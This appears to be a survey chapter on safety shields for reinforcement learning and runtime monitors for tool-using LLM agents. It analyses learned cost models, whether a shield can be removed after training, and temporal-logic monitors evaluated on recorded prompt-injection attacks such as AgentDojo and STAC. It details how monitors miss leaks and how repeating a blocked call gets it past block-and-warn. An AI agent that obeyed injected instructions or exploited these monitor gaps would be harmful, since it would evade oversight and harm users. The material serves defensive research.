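Four hundred thousand labels are far too many for a person to provide. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) reduces the number by choosing which runs to label. Its network estimates each run's total cost and how uncertain that estimate is, and the program requests labels for the runs with the most uncertain estimates. The program repeats this as the policy changes, because a new policy produces new kinds of run.

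TraCeS also uses labels for the beginnings of runs, which helps because a single label can fit several explanations. For W C L, step probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 multiply to 0.05, as do the values in the table, but much of the blame then falls on the first two steps. If someone also labels the beginning W C as safe, the first two probabilities must be close to 1, and the blame moves to the laboratory.

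The main tests covered 12 simulated tasks in which a run became unsafe once it had accumulated more than 25 units of cost. TraCeS had no access to the cost or the limit. Its average cost was below 25 in all 12 tasks, compared with five tasks for a simpler network that also had to learn both. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with access to the true cost, stayed below 25 in seven, partly because such methods tend to oscillate around the limit. TraCeS earned between 79 and 99 per cent of PPO-Lagrangian's reward in 11 tasks, and more in the other.

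However, average cost is a more lenient measure than the target, which was for 90 per cent of runs to be safe. In one task the average was 24.7, so many individual runs could have exceeded 25. TraCeS also needed many labels. It used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, and a 1,000-step run had 50 labels, one every 20 steps. The network had already trained on other labelled runs. With only 1,000 labelled runs per task after this initial training, the average cost still stayed below 25 in every task, but the reward was usually lower.

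In a small test, one person labelled whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled episodes for each of three training runs, TraCeS prevented falls more often than two other methods. But a fall is visible in a single state, so this test did not require the network's memory.

### What a learned rule lacks

The costs that TraCeS learns are useful for training, but Low and colleagues stress that they are not the true costs. The estimated cost tends to peak near the step where the total passes 25, although every earlier unit of cost contributed just as much. An engineer who used these estimates to find the cause of an unsafe run would mainly blame the last step.

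An engineer can check the washing automaton's three memory states by hand and prove that "contaminated" persists until the robot washes. The TraCeS summary is a short list of numbers with no predefined meanings. If the robot never waited long in the corridor during training, there is no guarantee that the network will still distinguish W from S after a 500-step wait.

A learned rule also doesn't give an exact set of violated states, so a designer can solve a safety game only for the network's approximation of the rule. If someone can write the rule down, the automaton is the better choice, and it needs no labelled runs.

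### Can the shield come off after training?

A shield during training prevents accidents, but it also hides their consequences from the policy. Unless the learning algorithm corrects for this, as RECREG does, the policy may keep choosing unsafe actions.

A policy trained with a shield can fail badly if engineers remove the shield. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots to cross a shared space with a safety filter, a shield for continuous movements that makes the smallest correction needed. Robots trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used RL algorithm, collided in 98 per cent of episodes without the filter. The algorithm had overvalued unsafe actions because the filter always corrected them. The training data also contained few near-collisions, so the policy had not learned how to recover from one.

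A penalty for blocked actions may not be enough to prepare an agent to act without a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that learned to play a snake game, some of them with a shield and a penalty of 100 points for every action it blocked. When the agents later played without a shield, the one trained without a shield outperformed all those trained with one. A possible reason is that the shielded agents were penalised for actions that might lead to a violation, while the unshielded agent experienced actual violations.

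Other policies keep their safe habits. Quint and colleagues trained Atari agents with a monitor that blocked any action about to break a rule, then removed it. The table shows violations per 100 steps:

| Game and rule | Ordinary agent | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: no four moves in the same direction | 13.59 | 0.09 |
| Breakout: no repeated left-right moves | 0.12 | 0.01 |
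| Breakout: keep the paddle near the ball | 13.40 | 0.11 |
| Seaquest: no four moves in the same direction | 9.74 | 8.30 |
| Seaquest: no quick return to the same place | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders: no four moves in the same direction | 10.88 | 14.62 |
| Space Invaders: no repeated left-right moves | 0.53 | 0.01 |

In five of the seven cases, violations stayed far below those of an ordinary agent. In the other two, they returned almost to that level or rose above it. Quint and colleagues observe that when a rule prevents useful behaviour, removing the block can raise both the score and the number of violations. But the score did not rise in either of these two cases, so the reason for the difference is unclear. An engineer can't assume that a policy has learned to follow a rule before testing the policy without the block, preferably in a simulator.

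One remedy, proposed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), is to remove the shield gradually by applying it only with some probability, so that the agent sometimes experiences the result of an unsafe action. This allows some violations during training, and the paper describes this as suitable when the shield is overcautious and the forbidden states are unfortunate but not critical.

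Gadipudi and colleagues avoid those violations. Their algorithm learns only from the actions that the robots carried out, after the filter's corrections. It also generates artificial near-collisions, computes the filter's response to each, and trains the policy to imitate that response. Without the filter, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17 per cent. Policies that received the full scene did worse, with collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting.

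Their proof bounds the probability of a collision only if the artificial situations cover those the robots later meet. Collisions are also single-state hazards. Transferring the washing rule in the same way would require artificial situations that are product states and a policy that reads the memory bit.

The simplest solution is to leave the safety filter on after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that an agent may come to depend on its filter but does not consider this a problem if the filter is always present. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can then learn the best safe policy without knowing about the filter, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the agent no more than necessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy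 learns to avoid needless corrections.

Real shields can fail, and more violations get through when the policy relies on the shield to block unsafe choices. Suppose a faulty sensor makes the washing robot's shield miss 1 per cent of unsafe choices. If the policy heads for the laboratory on half of 1,000 contaminated visits to the corridor, the shield will miss about five violations. If training has reduced those attempts to 1 per cent of visits, the expected number is 0.1. But if the policy reads its memory bit from the same faulty sensor, both may fail at once, and training will have added much less protection.

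## Monitors for language-model agents that use tools

An LLM agent can leak data through a sequence of permitted tool calls, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. The hazard has the same form as the washing robot's, with the file in place of the waste bay and the email in place of the laboratory. But the agent often has no equivalent of the sink. Once the file's text is in the model's input, the agent can't undo having read it, so the monitor's memory has to stay on "contaminated" for the rest of the session.

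### Calls, arguments and results

Nobody can list the states of an environment made up of mailboxes, databases and websites. Monitors for LLM agents therefore read the sequence of tool calls. Each call has a name and arguments, and the tool later returns a result. All three can supply labels:

| Part of the call | Example of a label | When the monitor knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the tool | The agent is sending an email | Before the call |
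| Arguments | The recipient is outside the company | Before the call |
| Result | The file contains credentials | After the call |

The last column limits what a monitor can block. The monitor sees a file's contents only after the agent has read the file, so it can use them to block a later email but not the read itself.

The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also stores facts that later rules may need, such as the caller's identity or a document's source, and running totals, such as the number of calls to a tool. Each label is a fixed test on the current call and this stored information. A program then compiles each rule into a DFA, as with the washing rule.

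### Rules with variables

Suppose an agent needs the user's approval before it deletes a file. A monitor with one bit for "the user has approved a deletion" is not enough. If the user approves the deletion of an old draft, and the agent deletes the draft and then the company accounts, the bit is on both times and the monitor raises no alarm. The approval has to be for the same file:

G ∀x (delete(x) → O approved(x))

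Here ∀x means "for every object x", and Oφ ("once φ") means that φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. A temporal logic with variables like x is called first-order.

A separate LTL rule for each file would be enough if an engineer knew all the files in advance, but an agent keeps encountering new file names, people and order numbers. In effect, the monitor starts a new two-state automaton whenever an object first appears. In practice, it can store the set of approved objects and check each deletion against that set. Its memory grows with the number of objects, so no fixed automaton can replace the monitor.

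Some rules need several variables. A payment rule, for example, has to match both the person and the amount, because approval to pay Ana £50 should not cover paying her £5,000. A rule may also have to connect different kinds of object. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shop's agent that may open an order only after it has looked up a customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. To check this rule, a monitor needs the result of the earlier lookup, the argument of the new call and a query to the shop's database.

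Approvals can also expire. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. One rule lets an agent export an object only if the user consented within the past 24 hours, so an export 48 hours after the user last consented breaks the rule. The monitor must therefore store the time of the latest consent for each object.

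### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested rules of this kind on recorded runs, without running any agents. Some of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. Others came from STAC, a set of 483 attack chains in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

Under five generic rules, an agent needs approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings. A program sorted tools into these five classes by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names. An existing monitor, MonPoly, then checked the STAC chains.

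| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |

The last rate is far too high for a monitor that blocks actions. If 1 per cent of runs contained a successful attack and the rest were harmless, only about 2 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the generic rules only to select runs for a person to review. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

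The AgentDojo figures are for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Across the 22 models for which AgentDojo supplies undefended runs, detection rates ranged from 48 to 92 per cent and false-alarm rates from 17 to 35 per cent. These ranges may not hold for newer agents, which may fall for different attacks and use tools differently.

### Why the generic rules lost their memory

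On AgentDojo, the generic rules did not use history. In each run, the user sends a single message that sets the task and has no later chance to approve an action. None of the benchmark's 68 tools records an approval either. The rule "moves money without an earlier approval" therefore gives the same verdict as "moves money", so it behaves like a single-state monitor even though it was written for one with memory.

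The result was worst in the banking tasks, where users often ask the agent to move money. The rules raised alarms in 97.4 per cent of successful attacks there, but also in 19 of 24 harmless runs.

STAC's conversations contain several user messages, but a search of those messages found permission before the harmful step in only three of the 483 chains. Neither benchmark records real times, so rules such as the 24-hour limit on consent could not be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues tried timed rules only on short logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that the monitor computes time limits correctly, but not that such rules catch real attacks.

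Other recordings do contain approvals. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the agent has to ask the user before it changes anything, and the user gives permission before the change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 runs. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection. A good test of these rules would need τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks in the same runs.

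The labels also caused errors. The program originally treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. This included tools that add people to Slack, a messaging service, or remove them from it, and each call to one of these tools suppressed every later alarm in the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent.

### What the data-bound rules gained

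Two banking runs can contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one, the agent pays a supplier whom the account has paid before. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. A rule about the type of action can't distinguish them, but this one can:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known(p))

A payee p counts as known if p appears as a sender or recipient in account data the agent has already seen. A similar rule for office tasks lets the agent email only people who have already appeared in an address book, calendar or other directory.

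| Rule | Successful attacks detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office, any message or export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

The banking rule removed almost half of the false alarms and lost about one detection in nine. The office rule removed two of seven false alarms and lost about one detection in 13. These gains are imprecise because there were so few harmless runs, so Kekatos and colleagues pooled runs from many models. In the pooled runs, the banking rule removed 75 false alarms and the office rule removed 37. Neither added any, which was guaranteed because each rule only narrows the generic one. Better evidence for the rules is that the false-alarm rate fell by a larger proportion than the detection rate.

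These rules are the study's best evidence that memory helps with LLM agents. The gain shrinks when all five rules run together, because a harmless run that no longer triggers one rule may still trigger another. Across all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, false alarms fell from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, and detection barely changed.

In 52.4 per cent of the successful GPT-4o attacks, a generic rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, usually by one call. In another 17.7 per cent, the first alarm came at the harmful call itself. This alarm could still prevent the harm, because a program can check a tool call before the tool runs, whereas for a robot an alarm at the moment of violation is too late. Some of the earlier alarms may have been coincidental, since the same rules also raise alarms at ordinary payments and emails.

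### SafetyDrift: predicting a leak

The monitor in *SafetyDrift* estimates the risk of a violation several calls ahead. It remembers three things about a run:

- the most sensitive data that the agent has accessed, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- the most powerful kind of tool that it has used, from reading through writing files and running code to using the network
- whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

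The first two can only rise. Together, the three give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 memory states, which 12 rules sort into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. If an agent reads sensitive customer records, its level becomes "mild". If it then sends an external email, which is irreversible, the level becomes "violated".

Like ProbGuard, *SafetyDrift* learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, here with the five risk levels as its states. It uses a separate chain for each of four kinds of task and raises an alarm when the probability of reaching "violated" within a set number of steps is too high. In research and communication tasks, an agent at "mild" has an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance is below 5 per cent from every level.

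The paper also concludes that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from its model, in which each level has some path to "violated" and a run never ends, whereas real agents finish their tasks and stop.

The paper compares the monitor with a keyword filter and with Claude Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, which judged each step alone or together with the three most recent actions.

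| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |
| Judge that sees one step | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Judge that also sees recent actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| *SafetyDrift* | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

Showing the judge some history made it raise more alarms without making it better at telling unsafe runs from safe ones. It detected two more violations and raised three more false alarms. These differences are small, and the history covered only three actions. A file the agent read ten calls ago would be missing from the judge's input, just as the waste bay drops out of a fixed window when the robot waits in the corridor. The result does not show how a judge with the full transcript would perform.

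*SafetyDrift* scores well, with an average lead time of 3.7 steps, but its test set makes the result hard to interpret. The 72 test runs come from 40 simulated tasks that the researchers wrote, and Claude Sonnet repeated each task up to ten times. The researchers divided the runs at random within each kind of task, so repeats of one task could be in both the training and the test data.

The definition of a violation also favours the monitor. The same 12 rules that set its risk levels determine which runs count as violations, based mostly on tool names and file sensitivity. An agent that reads customer records and emails a summary with all personal details removed still counts as having leaked data. The judge was not given this definition when deciding whether each action was unsafe.

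A much simpler monitor would do about as well. The numbers of violations across all 357 recorded runs were:

| Kind of task | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run in the first two groups, and never in the others, would detect 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent). *SafetyDrift* takes the kind of task as an input, so its score may come mainly from that and not from what the agent did. A fairer test would use tasks of one kind, about half of which end in a violation.

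### MENTOR: blocking a call and suggesting another

Blocking a call does not give an LLM agent an alternative. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with DynaGuard, a guard that uses a language model as a judge. In one run, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user to confirm them. The agent repeated the same calls until it reached the limit and never booked the flight.

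MENTOR is a shield that also suggests a permitted call. It starts from a company's written manual. For business trips, a simple manual might say that the agent must check the distance before booking, must not book flights under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Language models translate the manual into temporal rules. The first becomes

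¬(book_train(x, y) ∨ book_flight(x, y)) W check_distance(x, y)

where x and y are the two cities, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Another rule requires a successful booking before the run ends.

A program then turns the rules into a game between the agent and its environment, as with other shields. For each position in the game, it marks the calls that would make a violation unavoidable and the calls that would bring the agent closer to finishing its duties. A separate solver handles limits on arguments, such as the one on business class, because arguments can take too many values to list.

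Suppose a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason:

| Agent's call | MENTOR's response |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Block, and suggest checking the distance |
| Check the distance | Allow; the result is 700 km |
| Book a business-class flight | Block, and suggest economy |
| Book an economy flight | Allow |
| End the task | Allow, because the booking succeeded |

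If the agent tried to end the task before booking, MENTOR would refuse and remind it of the booking. MENTOR can therefore enforce unfinished duties during the run, whereas VIGIL checks them only afterward. The refusals stop after a set number of calls, so an agent that never makes progress can still end the task with its duty unfulfilled.

MENTOR can deliver its advice by adding a message to the tool's output, which is the simpler method, or by changing the probabilities with which the model chooses its next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the model is about to write the name of a tool and gives 70 per cent to "book", 10 per cent to "check" and 20 per cent to other permitted tools. MENTOR sets "book" to zero and adds 50 percentage points to "check", raising it to 60. The probabilities now total 80 per cent, so after rescaling "check" has 60/80, or 75 per cent. The second method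 requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide.

### How well MENTOR works

The main tests used four groups of tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark by the same research group. The agent attempted each task five times, and the table shows the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded.

| Group | Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini: alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: alone | With MENTOR |
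|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 47 | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 43 | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 57 | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 44 | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every figure rose, though with about 50 tasks per group the smaller gains could be due to chance. Even with MENTOR, GPT-5.4 mini failed at least one of its five attempts on 60 per cent of the retail tasks.

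On AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group, the messages raised the success rate of Llama 3.1, a small open model, from 0 to 76 per cent in banking and to 85 per cent in healthcare. On MANTRA, the same model sometimes ignored the messages and repeated blocked calls, and the token method helped it more.

Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with other guards on four open models. MENTOR with messages had a higher average success rate on single attempts than AgentSpec, a system of fixed rules, in 14 of 16 comparisons. AgentSpec did slightly better in the other two, both with Qwen3.6, the largest of the four models. Suggestions may matter less for a model that can find a permitted call without help.

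MENTOR's proof-based part depends on language models for two steps. First, a model translates the manual into formulas. MENTOR tests these against example runs, but the tests don't prove that the formulas match the manual. The second step is labelling, in which a model extracts facts such as the distance or the reason for travel from the user's request and some tool outputs, which are in ordinary English. Labelling errors can make the shield block correct calls and require incorrect ones. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, an agent built on Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80 per cent of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With Qwen3 as the labeller, it did so on only 5 per cent, far worse than with no shield.

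Checking arguments also mattered for scoring the tests. In one group of tasks from a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, an agent had to look up a patient's details and use them to register the patient. The benchmark's scorer ignored arguments. Among the runs it counted as successful, 68 per cent of those by unshielded Qwen3 had registered a patient with details that did not match the lookups, compared with none of those with MENTOR's messages.

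### Warning the agent or ending the run

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) compare two simpler responses to violations of first-order temporal rules over calls, arguments and results. "Block-and-warn" blocks a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent makes the same call again. The stricter "soft-block" ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure and scored each run by the weighted share of rules obeyed.

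Block-and-warn raised the average scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two models that scored highest without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 0.60 to 0.87 with block-and-warn but fell to 0.53 with soft-block, which ends runs early and leaves required steps undone. In the published averages, soft-block was the worst of the three settings for three models, although the number given in the article's text is four.

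These scores measure how well an agent follows a procedure, not how much harm it causes. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names such as "tool_a", so no violation could hurt anyone. Block-and-warn is also unsuitable for a call that must never happen, because the agent can get the call through by repeating it.

Ending a run can cause harm too. If a monitor stops an agent after it has charged a customer's card but before it has made the booking, the customer has paid for nothing. Elkoussy and Perez point out that some violations may call for undoing earlier steps or handing the task to a person, but their two settings do neither.
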